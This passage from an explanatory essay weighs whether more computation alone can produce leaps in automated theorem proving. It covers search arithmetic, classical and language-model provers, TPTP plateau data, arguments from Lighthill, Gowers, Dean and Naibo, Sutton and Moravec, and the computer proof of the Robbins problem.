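# Can more computation alone produce leaps in automated theorem proving, or does search hit a ceiling?

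## What the dispute is about

An automated theorem prover is a program that looks for a proof of a given mathematical statement without human help. Makers of chips and software use provers to show that a design is free of certain errors, and mathematicians use them on open questions. Almost all provers work by search: they generate possible steps or whole proofs and test them until one succeeds. Search uses computation, which keeps getting cheaper, so anyone forecasting the field has to ask what would change if today's provers had a thousand times more of it. Some people expect that provers would start solving kinds of problems they can't solve today. Others expect a modest number of extra theorems and then little more until somebody finds a better method.

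Both views are old. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first provers, forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Neither happened in that time. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the state of AI in Britain and blamed the disappointment in theorem proving on a "combinatorial explosion" that was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". The philosophers Dean and Naibo quote both the forecast and the review, and largely side with Lighthill, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024).

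### How a proof search works

A formal proof is a list of statements ending in the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom, which is assumed without proof, or follows from earlier statements by an inference rule. The best-known rule derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Checking a proof is routine, but finding one is harder because many rules can apply to many statements at each point. The options form a tree, with the axioms at the root and one branch for each possible next step. A proof is a path from the root to the theorem.

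A program can explore the tree without any mathematical insight. It tries every one-step proof, then every two-step proof, and so on. Every proof has a finite length, so if one exists, the program will eventually find it. Logicians call a procedure complete if it can find a proof of every provable statement.

In general, nobody can say beforehand how long a search for a proof will have to run. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell for every statement of first-order logic whether it has a proof. (First-order logic is the standard formal language for objects, their properties and their relations. With suitable axioms, it can express practically all of current mathematics.) *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012) points out that this rules out a general time limit. Suppose a program could compute, for any statement, a maximum length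 for its shortest proof, if it has one. It could then check every candidate proof up to that length and answer "no proof" if none worked. This would determine whether any given statement has a proof, which Church and Turing showed no algorithm can do.

The length of a provable statement's shortest proof has an upper bound, but that bound isn't computable. Lacerda (2014), in *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver*, treats a breadth-first prover and the statement it works on as a single program, which halts if the statement has a proof. The Busy Beaver function gives the most that any halting program of a given length can do before it stops, so its value at the combined length of prover and statement limits the size of the shortest proof. Because the function grows faster than any computable function, this limit is useless for deciding how long to search.

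Church and Turing showed that no procedure can correctly decide, for every statement, whether it is provable. This result, called undecidability, doesn't put any particular theorem out of reach, but it limits what a user can infer when a prover gives no answer. After a week without an answer, the user of a complete prover cannot tell whether the statement is unprovable or has a proof that the prover would find on the eighth day. *Foundations* (2020), a survey of the logic behind proof assistants, concludes only that search and human input are "in a sense" unavoidable.

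A guarantee of an answer also doesn't help much by itself. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, is decidable, which means that some algorithm always stops with the right answer. But Michael Rabin and Michael Fischer proved in the 1970s that every such algorithm needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentences of n symbols, where c is a fixed constant and n is large enough. Adding 1/c symbols to the sentence squares this bound. Rabin took the result as a sign that the poor performance of theorem provers was inherent. However, the result concerns worst cases, and the conjectures that interest mathematicians may not be among them.

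### Why a faster machine adds steps and a better method multiplies them

For forecasting, the exponential growth in the number of candidate proofs matters more than undecidability. Suppose a prover has 10 possible continuations at each step and needs a proof 12 steps long. There are 10^12 candidates, which the prover can test in 11.6 days at a million per second. A machine 1,000 times faster could test 10^15 candidates in the same time, which would extend the search by only three steps, to proofs of 15 steps.

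Go back to the old machine and improve the method, so that the prover can discard half of the continuations as hopeless. With 5 in place of 10, the same 10^12 candidates now reach proofs of about 17 steps. The quantity that changed is the effective branching factor, the average number of continuations that a search really has to explore at each step. If a prover can afford N candidates and its effective branching factor is b, the length of proof it can reach is

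d = log N / log b.

| Effective branching factor | Steps reached with 10^12 candidates | Steps reached with 10^15 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.9 | 49.8 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 12 | 15 |
| 100 | 6 | 7.5 |

The arithmetic of search illustrates Lighthill's complaint. Multiplying the computation by a given factor adds the same number of steps to a prover's reach, however far it had already got, whereas reducing the branching factor, b, multiplies the reach. Cutting b from 10 to 5 extends it by 43 per cent, which adds five steps for a prover that had reached 12 and 43 steps for one that had reached 100.

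The same formula can be used to answer him. As b approaches 1, the gain from a thousandfold speed-up becomes very large, and at b = 1.1 it adds about 72 steps. Raw speed therefore helps a prover that already picks its steps well much more than one that searches blindly. The model is crude, because real searches do not branch evenly and a single step that cites a powerful lemma (an intermediate result proved once and then used in a larger proof) can replace thousands of smaller ones.

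### The provers that supply the evidence

Saturation provers, the classical tools for first-order logic, prove statements by contradiction. Schulz (2026), in *Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness*, calls saturation the predominant paradigm among high-performance systems. *When Agda met Vampire* (Šinkarovs and Rawson, 2026) explains how this works in the prover Vampire. The program negates the statement to be proved, adds the negation to the axioms, and rewrites everything as clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". It then derives consequences until it reaches the empty clause, a plain contradiction. To prove that 12 is even, it might start with "x is not divisible by 4, or x is even", "12 is divisible by 4" and the negated goal "12 is not even". The first and third give "12 is not divisible by 4", which contradicts the second. On real problems, the prover also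 derives many clauses that the proof doesn't need. Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, notes that Vampire can generate thousands to millions of clauses within seconds, and that its most important choice is which clause to work on next. A perfect rule for that choice would pick only clauses that end up in the proof, and no search would remain. A prover's guidance is whatever ranks the clauses. In existing provers, this is a set of hand-written heuristics, such as preferring old clauses and short ones, or a trained network.

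SAT solvers handle a simpler language, in which variables are only true or false. Given a formula, a solver determines whether some assignment of values makes it true. With n variables there are 2^n assignments, so the search must end, but it can take too long to be useful. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, note that theorists use the problem as their model of worst-case hardness, while engineers use solvers daily on formulas from hardware and software. Much of modern solvers' practical success comes from learning from contradictions. When a partial assignment leads to a contradiction, the solver works out the cause and adds a clause that prevents the same mistake in the rest of the search.

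Marijn Heule and Oliver Kullmann give a small example in *The Science of Brute Force* (2017). The task is to colour the numbers 1 to 9 red or blue so that no sum a + b = c, with a smaller than b, has all three numbers in one colour. There are 512 colourings. If 1 and 3 are both blue, then 2 must be red (1 + 2 = 3) and so must 4 (1 + 3 = 4). That makes 6 blue (2 + 4 = 6), so 7 and 9 must be red (1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9). But then 2 + 7 = 9 is all red, so those two choices rule out 128 colourings. With well-chosen splits, six cases are enough to show that no colouring works. The same style of reasoning proved that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot be coloured so that neither colour contains a Pythagorean triple, a solution of a² + b² = c². There are 2^7825 ways to colour those numbers, and the proof takes up 200 terabytes. If colourings were checked one by one, a machine a thousand times faster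 could handle only about ten more numbers.

The newest kind of automated theorem prover uses a language model, a network trained to continue text, to write proofs in Lean. Lean is a formal language and a program that checks every step of a proof. Writing a proof in Lean takes mathematicians much longer than writing it on paper, as Asterisk's *Automating Math* describes. A language model can produce a candidate proof or next step in seconds. Lean accepts or rejects it, and after a rejection the system tries again, often using Lean's error message. The model guides the search, which consists largely of sampling from it. The usual score is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k independent attempts. Unlike breadth-first search, sampling doesn't work through the possibilities systematically. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability one in a thousand, a thousand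 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of solving it. If the probability is one in a billion, a thousand attempts have about a one in a million chance.

Game-playing programs search trees, as theorem provers do. A chess program considers its moves, the possible replies and the answers to those replies, then scores the positions at the end of each line. Simon and Newell discussed the two fields together in 1958, and forecasters still do. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, for example, argues that formal proofs resemble board games because a machine can easily judge success, and that such domains have needed relatively little research effort to reach superhuman play. Games are useful evidence mainly because performance in them is so well measured. Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts their results, go back decades, and an experimenter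 can double a program's thinking time and measure the gain. But a chess program can win by making fewer mistakes than its opponent, while a single gap invalidates a proof. Games also end within a bounded number of moves, while proofs can be of any length. And chess has no close equivalent of a lemma, which later proofs can use as a single step. Chess results can therefore suggest what patterns to look for in theorem proving, but not at what point the gains from more computation will change.

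### What "compute alone" might mean

Taken literally, "compute alone" means running the same prover, unchanged, on the same problem for a month instead of a minute. The arithmetic above describes this case, and Lighthill seems to have had it in mind.

People who work with language models usually mean something looser by "more computation alone". They keep the trained model fixed and use more computation on each problem (inference compute), by sampling more attempts or letting the model reason for longer. No human adds an idea about the problem, but the model may write a plan, read an error message and change its approach, so the extra computation need not just extend the same blind enumeration.

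The widest reading holds fixed only the design of the network, the kind of data and the learning procedure. The developer spends more training compute, which is the computation used to learn the guidance beforehand, and gets a different and presumably better model. In the formula, this lowers b, whereas a longer search only raises N. Whether it still counts as compute *alone* is partly a matter of definition, but the difference affects forecasts either way, because a lower b multiplies the reach and a higher N only adds to it.

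A 2024 exchange in the Lean community's chat archive shows how easily the readings of the question get confused. A user asked how many more lemmas Aesop, a search procedure built for Lean, could prove if it had "an enormous number of heartbeats". Heartbeats are Lean's unit for a time budget, so this was literally a question about compute alone. Jason Rute, a researcher in machine learning for theorem proving, replied that this would be a good application for neural approaches, "which typically scale better for longer times", and added that a system could learn overnight from the lemmas it had solved. His reply was sensible as practical advice, but it changed the method and added training, so it did not answer the question about Aesop.

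### Jumps and ceilings

A jump is a large gain in which problems can be solved, over a modest increase in computation or a short time. It can come from a break in the curve, where a prover that could solve almost no problems of a certain kind can solve a great many with slightly more computation. But a smooth curve can also produce a jump. Take a famous theorem whose shortest proof has 15 steps, with 10 possible continuations at each. The old machine needs almost 32 years to try all the candidates, and the new one needs 11.6 days. The curve has risen smoothly from 12 steps to 15, as the formula requires, but mathematicians who cared about that theorem see a problem nobody could solve become solvable in under two weeks. If many important theorems happen to have proofs of about the same difficulty, they will be proved at about the same time.

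"Ceiling" is the more ambiguous word. In its strongest sense, it means an absolute limit, a set of problems that no amount of computation will ever solve. Such problems exist, since Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent and reasonably strong system of axioms leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. These are the only problems that a complete prover can never solve. Forecasters more often mean a practical plateau, beyond which any affordable increase in computation adds almost no solved problems. Users of classical provers call the start of this plateau the Peter Principle Point, the running time after which a prover solves few further problems. The practical sense is the relevant one for forecasts, because computing budgets run out long before provers reach the absolute limit.

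Some people also say "ceiling" when they mean logarithmic returns. If a set of theorems is spread evenly over proof lengths, each tenfold increase in computation lets the prover with 10 continuations per step search one step further, which adds the same number of new theorems each time. The number of theorems proved rises steeply and then looks flat when plotted against computation, but it forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computation. A pessimist can show the first graph and an optimist the second. Both graphs are correct, and both people would expect a thousandfold increase in computation to add the same number of new theorems.

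Much of the disagreement comes from reading the question in different ways. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* points to the leap AI made in four years, from struggling with grade-school mathematics to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. But developers changed their models, training and methods over those years, so the record is consistent with the view that a fixed prover would stall. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, Dean and Naibo argue for a limit from the difficulty of deciding provability in general. They apply it to future advances in AI as well as to faster machines, which is a far broader claim than a plateau for one program. Yet they also grant that nothing in principle rules out an automated system resolving a question of Millennium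 Prize stature by something close to brute force, so they do not hold that any particular famous theorem is absolutely out of reach.

The remaining dispute is narrower, and evidence can bear on it. People who agree to hold the trained model fixed can still disagree about how small the effective branching factor is on the theorems that matter, and so about whether a thousandfold increase in inference compute lets the search go three steps deeper or seventy. People who allow more training can disagree about whether it will keep lowering that factor or whether a new idea is needed first.

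## The case that search hits a ceiling

People who expect a ceiling think that the effective branching factor on interesting theorems is large and that faster machines don't reduce it. James Lighthill made this case in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), written for the Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science. The council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants and wanted an outsider's opinion. Lighthill worked on fluid dynamics and spent two months on the report. John McCarthy pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field.

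Lighthill used "combinatorial explosion" to mean that the number of ways to combine a program's facts grows explosively with the number of facts. The proof procedures of the 1950s and early 1960s had failed because of this growth, although logic guarantees that they are complete. Lighthill's positive thesis, which gets less attention, was that the methods that worked were heuristic, meaning that the program stores a large amount of knowledge that people have gained from solving the same type of problem. For example, a program that looks for a route through a graph needs a human estimate of how close each node is to the goal. He thought this dependence on human intelligence was a serious setback for the bolder hopes about AI.

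Confidence in AI among British academics and funders collapsed after the report and took almost a decade to return. Lighthill relied on the published literature and what researchers told him, and some of his judgements proved wrong. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach and expected little from machine learning, but programs later learned to recognise handwriting from examples.

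Fourteen years after the report, Lenat and Feigenbaum generalized the point about human knowledge in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They argued that a program performs a complex task well mainly because it contains specific knowledge about that task. Their main example was Dendral, a program that works out a molecule's structure from laboratory data. Given the formula C20H43N, Dendral had to find the right arrangement of atoms and bonds, and each kind of chemical knowledge reduced the number of candidates.

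| Knowledge added to Dendral | Structures left to consider |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Valences of the atoms | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Chemical first principles | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data | 1 |

Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that getting the same effect from speed would require a machine with 43 million processors. More generally, they argued that faster or more parallel hardware removes a constant factor from the running time, while knowledge "may chip at the exponent". In the formula d = log N / log b, hardware raises N and knowledge lowers b.

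Dendral is weaker evidence about mathematics than it looks. The first four rows of the table cut the number of candidates by a factor of only 40, and the rest of the reduction came from the NMR rules. NMR measures the actual molecule, so most of the reduction came from new data about the answer, and there is no comparable measurement for an unproved theorem.

Lenat had also written two programs that explored mathematics. The first, AM, applied a few hundred heuristics to about 100 simple concepts to see what it would discover. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand processor hours in half a dozen fields. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected computing time to be the eventual limit, but concluded that both programs had started with too little knowledge to keep learning. A measurement would be more convincing than a diagnosis by the programs' builder, but few people had run a discovery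 program for so long.

Their one concession to speed was that a large enough constant-factor speedup could suffice where the target stays fixed, as with beating every human at chess. They conceded much less to learning, because they thought a program would need a broad base of everyday knowledge, written by hand, before it could learn efficiently. They estimated that writing it would take about two person-centuries and $50 million. Lenat spent decades on such a base without getting a program that took over its own learning, while language models acquired their knowledge from text. So the two men could be right that power comes from knowledge but wrong that people have to write that knowledge by hand. If training supplies the knowledge, more training compute can raise the ceiling.

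### Proofs without large searches

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, makes a related argument specific to proofs. According to CCIMI's *Human oriented automatic theorem proving*, a page about his project at a Cambridge mathematics institute, a program can't combine large searches more than a very few times before the total becomes unmanageable. Suppose each key step of a proof requires a search through a million options, and the program tests a million per second. If it learns whether a step was right only by completing the proof, one step takes a second, two take 11.6 days and three take about 32,000 years. Mathematicians find proofs with many more hard steps than that. Gowers infers that they aren't doing large searches, and that a theorem-proving program should copy whatever they do instead.

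Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013) built a first program along these lines. It wrote up its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which they said was possible only because the program closely mirrored how mathematicians think. They hoped that later programs in the series would solve problems no fully automatic prover had solved. In *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, Gowers wrote that many problems an averagely good undergraduate could do were far beyond the best programs, and that there seemed to be an impasse on some kinds of problem.

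The arithmetic assumes that the program gets no feedback until the end. If it can recognise a good first step as soon as it finds one, the three searches take three seconds in total. Gowers's argument is therefore strongest against a prover that can't judge its own partial progress. It doesn't show that this judgement must come from rules written by people. Azerbayev (2022), in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, expected the study of how people find proofs to be very fruitful, but doubted that anyone could turn the results into an old-style rule-based program. The way people find proofs may be too obscure to write down, as was the way they play Go.

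In describing the project, Gowers accepted that important parts of finding a proof may rest on pattern recognition, which machine learning handles better than fixed rules do. He has since become less sure of the approach. According to the abstract of his later Isaac Newton Institute talk, *What role is there, if any, for human-oriented automatic theorem proving today?*, he defends it "more tentatively" after the advances in AI, and in May 2026 he again revised his view of language models' mathematical ability upward by a fairly large amount. This change of mind is compatible with his original complaint about large searches, because a language model that proposes a handful of good steps also avoids them.

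### Where classical provers stop

The best measurements of where search stops come from the TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), the standard library of test problems for classical provers. Sutcliffe, Fuchs and Suttner (2000), in *Progress in Automated Theorem Proving, 1997–1999*, used its records to argue that the field was making progress, which not everybody believed. They quoted a journal referee who called search-based provers misguided and wanted the authors of a paper about them to drink the cup of Socrates for corrupting the young. (The referee still recommended publication.)

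Their paper explains how to find a prover's Peter Principle Point by running the prover on a large set of similar problems and plotting the processor time of each solution. The solutions are sorted from fastest to slowest, with rank on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis. The curve stays low for most of its length, then turns sharply upwards at the Peter Principle Point. The name comes from the joke that employees get promoted until they reach a job they can't do.

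Sutcliffe and colleagues wrote that beyond the turn, a linear increase in processor time would not produce significantly more solutions. According to TPTP's teaching slides, *Resource Limit Independence*, every system in the library's records has such a point. TPTP's *Approaches to Proving Hard Theorems* gives users who reach this point two options, improving the prover or restating the theorem in an easier form.

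The library's maintainers therefore think a limit of five minutes per problem is enough. To assess progress from 2015 to 2023, they used results from 87 provers and prover variants. In 1,091,026 runs of up to 300 seconds of processor time, these found 432,718 solutions, a success rate of 39.6 per cent. That figure averages weak and strong programs, which solve a much larger share between them. Of the 25,325 problems they analysed, at least one prover solved 78 per cent in 2015 and 80 per cent in 2023. No prover could solve 5,563 of the problems when they entered the library, and 1,009 of those have since been solved at some point. The net gain over the eight years was only 465, presumably because new versions of provers also fail on some problems that older versions could solve.

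Two percentage points in eight years looks like a plateau, and progress was visibly slower than in the five years before. The maintainers were unsure why, but the explanations they considered were about people and methods. Developers had spent their time extending provers to richer languages, and newcomers struggled to compete with established systems. Much of the work on machine learning dealt with large sets of similar problems, which helps little on a library this varied. Some developers also worried that CASC, the annual competition between provers, encouraged small improvements, and its organisers planned a new division for hard problems in response.

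The eight-year record measures how fast provers improved under a fixed time limit. The only evidence on the effect of longer runs is the plots of solution times. The case for a ceiling is weak here, because Sutcliffe and colleagues fitted exponential curves to those plots, and an exponential has no special point where it turns. It looks flat and then steep on any scale, and where it seems to turn depends on how far up the vertical axis goes. If the curve kept its shape, it would seem to turn whether the plot ended at three seconds or three days.

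On an exponential curve, multiplying the time by a given factor always adds the same number of solutions. A worked example in the 2000 paper gives a rough estimate of that number. The best provers of 1997 together solved 181 of 314 problems, the slowest in 831 seconds. The best provers of late 1999 solved 219, the slowest in 508 seconds. To separate the effect of better methods from that of faster machines, Sutcliffe and colleagues estimated that hardware had become at most 2.23 times as fast, so they counted 508 seconds on the new machines as 1,132 on the old ones. The fitted curve implies that the 1997 provers would have solved 184 problems in that time, three more than they did and 35 fewer than the new provers.

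So 36 per cent more time let the old provers solve about three more problems. The corresponding calculation for the new provers gives about one. If those rates held, a thousandfold increase in time would add something like 70 problems for the old provers and 20 for the new, while new methods and machines together had added 38 in two and a half years. These estimates are very rough because they rest on differences of one and three problems, and nobody knows whether the curves keep their shape over three more orders of magnitude, but both extrapolations show some gain. The statement about linear increases is well supported, but it doesn't settle what a thousandfold increase would do.

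The plots also describe provers with fixed settings. A modern prover usually divides its five minutes among a schedule of strategies, which are different settings for choosing clauses and applying rules, and runs each for a few seconds. A schedule designed for 300 seconds may make poor use of 3,000. SnakeForV, a 2022 variant of Vampire, discovers strategies and builds schedules from them in a new way. In one class of problems, it solved 26 that no prover had ever solved, under the same time limit as before. Its developers had changed the method, which fits the case for a ceiling. But a program discovers strategies by trying many of them on sample problems, so part of the gain came from computation done in advance.

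Much longer runs are rare in the published record. In the best-known one, the specialised prover EQP settled the Robbins problem, an open question in algebra, after eight days of computing in 1996. That is about 2,300 times the library's limit. Dean and Naibo note that this run followed weeks of failed runs with other settings, so patience and a good choice of settings both contributed.

### The argument from computational complexity

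Dean and Naibo want a conclusion that would hold even with faster machines or better schedules. Their argument has three premises. The first, which connects mathematics to computer science, is that finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics and amounts to deciding whether a given statement follows from a given set of axioms. On this premise, the difficulty of finding proofs is the computational complexity of that decision problem, meaning how the work needed to solve it grows with the size of the statement. In their paper they call this an accurate measure, but in the later summary they call it only an approximation.

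The second premise is that this decision problem is very hard for most theories of interest. No algorithm solves it when the axioms are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Among weaker theories, the Presburger result rules out a practical algorithm even for addition alone, and deciding the theory that covers Euclidean geometry takes at least exponential time in the worst case. For plain propositional logic, the language of SAT solvers, every known method takes exponential time on some formulas, and most computer scientists believe no method can avoid this.

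According to the third premise, no computer that people can build and use will decide arbitrary cases of such a problem. Dean and Naibo consider whether the chips behind modern AI avoid this limit by doing many calculations at once. A real chip has a fixed number of units, so it speeds up the work only by a constant factor. Unlimited parallelism would overcome the explosion, but the laws of physics would stop a machine from adding processors without limit.

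They conclude from these premises that advances in computing, including AI, will not radically change the inherent difficulty of settling significant open questions.

The second and third premises rest on theorems and standard assumptions, but the first has a problem. A complexity result of this kind is about the worst case, and mathematicians don't pose statements at random. Rabin's theorem with Fischer guarantees only that at least one very hard sentence exists at every sufficiently great length. It doesn't establish how common such sentences are, though Rabin wrote in 1974 that proofs of rather short sentences would be impractically long "very often, perhaps even almost always".

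Dean and Naibo acknowledge that the questions mathematicians choose to ask may be easier than the general case. Their example is testing whether a number is prime, which used to be hard in general, although there has long been a quick test for Mersenne numbers, which are one less than a power of two. Gowers begins from a similar observation. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of up to a given length is NP-complete, so computer scientists think it takes exponential time in the worst case. Yet people find long and complicated proofs, so the statements they work on must have features that make the search manageable. Gowers wants to know what those features are. If they exist, a machine might exploit them too.

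A logician who commented on Dean and Naibo's summary accepted that complexity theory rules out godlike machines, but couldn't see why it would stop AI from finding proofs much faster than people do. Whatever makes open questions hard for computers also makes them hard for mathematicians, so complexity theory doesn't favour either.

Dean and Naibo support the argument by examining what automation had achieved by 2024, including the Robbins problem, the colouring of Pythagorean triples, and an improved bound in combinatorics that a language model helped to find. They argue that all three relied on a form of brute force, in which the program generated and tested candidates in an order that did not depend on the mathematical content of the question. They also argue that the questions had a simple logical form, called Σ1. A Σ1 statement asserts that there is a number with some property that a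 program can check. If the statement is true, a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually confirm it.

Most famous conjectures are at least as logically complex as a Π1 statement, which asserts that *every* number has a checkable property. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Trying numbers one at a time can refute such a statement but never prove it. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is equivalent to a Π1 statement. As far as Dean and Naibo knew in 2025, automation had settled no significant open question of this form. Mathematicians, they noted by contrast, have usually settled such questions by analogy, by borrowing from distant subjects or by inventing new theories.

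The point about logical form is weaker than it appears, because a prover can search for a proof instead of trying numbers, and "this statement has a proof" is a Σ1 claim whatever the statement is. Dean and Naibo classify the Robbins problem as Σ1 on these grounds, since EQP was searching for a derivation. By the same reasoning, the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also Σ1. They acknowledge that provability has this form, which is why they never ruled out a brute-force proof of a famous conjecture. The practical ceiling depends on how long such a proof is and how many wrong turns a program will take before finding it, neither of which can be inferred from logical form.

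Dean and Naibo also wrote that people might come to regard their argument as obsolete if automation succeeded often enough to show that the cases mathematicians care about are within its reach. Their observation that automation had settled no significant Π1 conjecture stops being true after a single AI proof of one. A series of such proofs is strong evidence against using worst-case complexity to measure how hard mathematicians' questions are, though it doesn't refute the complexity theorems themselves. It also doesn't count against Lighthill, Lenat and Feigenbaum, or Gowers, who denied only that a search with little knowledge to guide it would get that far.

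## The case that computation produces leaps

People who expect leaps accept that human knowledge helps a program at first, but they doubt that it keeps helping. They credit the largest advances to methods that can use whatever computation becomes available. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and reward), made the best-known case for this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use growing computation are "ultimately the most effective", by a large margin.

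Sutton's reason is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Most researchers work as if they will always have the machines they have now, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available. Sutton sees the same pattern in one field after another. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which always helps in the short term, but then the gains level off and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead.

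Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people didn't play that way. Search succeeded in Go about 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play, and Sutton finds similar histories in speech recognition and computer vision. Lighthill also described a ceiling, but he attributed it to programs' lack of human knowledge, whereas Sutton attributes it to their dependence on that knowledge.

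Sutton's claim is about methods that keep improving as computation grows, and he names only two, search and learning. It doesn't imply that a particular program will improve if it runs longer. In his account of speech and games, success came when computation was plentiful and "a means was found to put it to good use", so it depended on the method as well. In the formula d = log N / log b, search uses computation to raise N, and learning uses it to lower b. A classical prover with hand-written guidance can use it only to raise N.

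The essay doesn't discuss theorem proving, and Sutton chose his examples knowing how they had turned out. He also doesn't say how much results improve with a given increase in computation. His word "ultimately" could mean after the next tenfold increase or the next millionfold one, so a forecaster needs more evidence than the essay provides.

### Moravec's forecast from hardware

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI programs tend to improve as fast as their developers get faster machines. He measured speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image. The human retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, equivalent to 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec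 estimated its power at 100 million MIPS. He expected machines of that speed to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

This forecast was largely accurate about hardware. Graphics cards that cost one or two thousand dollars in the 2020s perform roughly that many arithmetic operations per second. Sutton's distinction applies here too, because classical provers benefit little from such cards, while neural networks benefit a great deal.

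Moravec also blamed a lack of computing power for the failures that Lighthill described. General computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, because the growing number of research groups were short of money and bought cheaper machines. If he was right, Lighthill was reviewing a field that had barely tried more computation. From 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year. One of the first results Moravec pointed to was a 1996 computer proof of a conjecture by Herbert Robbins, found on a 50-MIPS machine, and he expected more to follow.

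Moravec's own adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Robin Hanson raised another difficulty when he and Moravec discussed the forecast (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), asking whether progress follows the speed of the median researcher's computer. If it does, he noted, we could speed it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Few people would expect that to work, presumably because fast machines help partly by letting many people test many ideas. The Robbins proof is a good example.

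### The Robbins problem

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to derive all of it. Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". Two of the equations say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third is

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation, with one fewer "not", could replace it:

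n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

In ordinary logic this is true, since "x or y" and "x or not y" both hold exactly when x does. The problem is whether Huntington's equation follows from Robbins's. Neither man could find a proof or a counterexample, and the logician Alfred Tarski gave the problem to many of his students and colleagues. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation* explains that every finite system that satisfies Robbins's equation also satisfies Huntington's. Any counterexample would therefore have to be infinite, so trying small examples on a computer could not find one.

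Around 1980 Steve Winker reduced the problem to an easier one. He proved by hand, with some insight from computer searches, that it would be enough to find two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). William McCune, at Argonne National Laboratory, gave this version to EQP, a prover he had written for equations. EQP started from Robbins's equation and the assumption that no such C and D exist, and looked for a contradiction. It found one on 10 October 1996. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) reports that the search took about 8 days on one processor and about 30 megabytes of memory. McCune then used EQP's proof to guide an older prover, Otter, to a more detailed version that a simple checking program could verify.

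According to Dean and Naibo, EQP attempted about 2.6 million rewriting steps during that search and generated 49,548 equations. The resulting proof was short. McCune's journal version, *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, uses another of Winker's conditions, C + D = C, and Dean and Naibo describe that derivation as 13 lines long.

Faster and larger machines contributed to the success, by a factor of perhaps 30 to 50. At 50 MIPS, the 8-day run took about 35 trillion instructions. One of Moravec's 1-MIPS machines would have needed 400 days, which was feasible in the 1980s. Memory would have been the larger obstacle, because Moravec's rule of thumb gives such a machine about one megabyte.

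The improvements in method were at least as important. EQP treats sums that differ only in order or grouping as the same expression, which saves it from deriving each version separately. But two expressions can then match in an enormous number of ways, so McCune added a heuristic that keeps only the simplest matches. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives an example in which the heuristic cuts 1,044,569 possible matches to 139, a factor of about 7,500 on a single step. This is an extreme case, but it directly reduces the branching factor, and no machine of the 1990s was 7,500 times as fast as its predecessor. The heuristic also makes EQP incomplete, because it can block every path to a proof.

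McCune also did more than the phrase "automatic proof" suggests. Marciszewski (1997), in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, quotes him as writing that it wasn't a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He made many runs, looked at the output and adjusted the settings. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article, adapted from one by McCune, reports fourteen searches of several days each and about five weeks of processor time in all. Moravec's figure of five weeks for the proof therefore includes the failed searches.

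A defender of computation can reply that the human contributions were less essential than they looked. In later searches, EQP derived Huntington's equation without Winker's shortcut. Trying different settings over fourteen runs is also a kind of search, and a program could do it given enough computing time.

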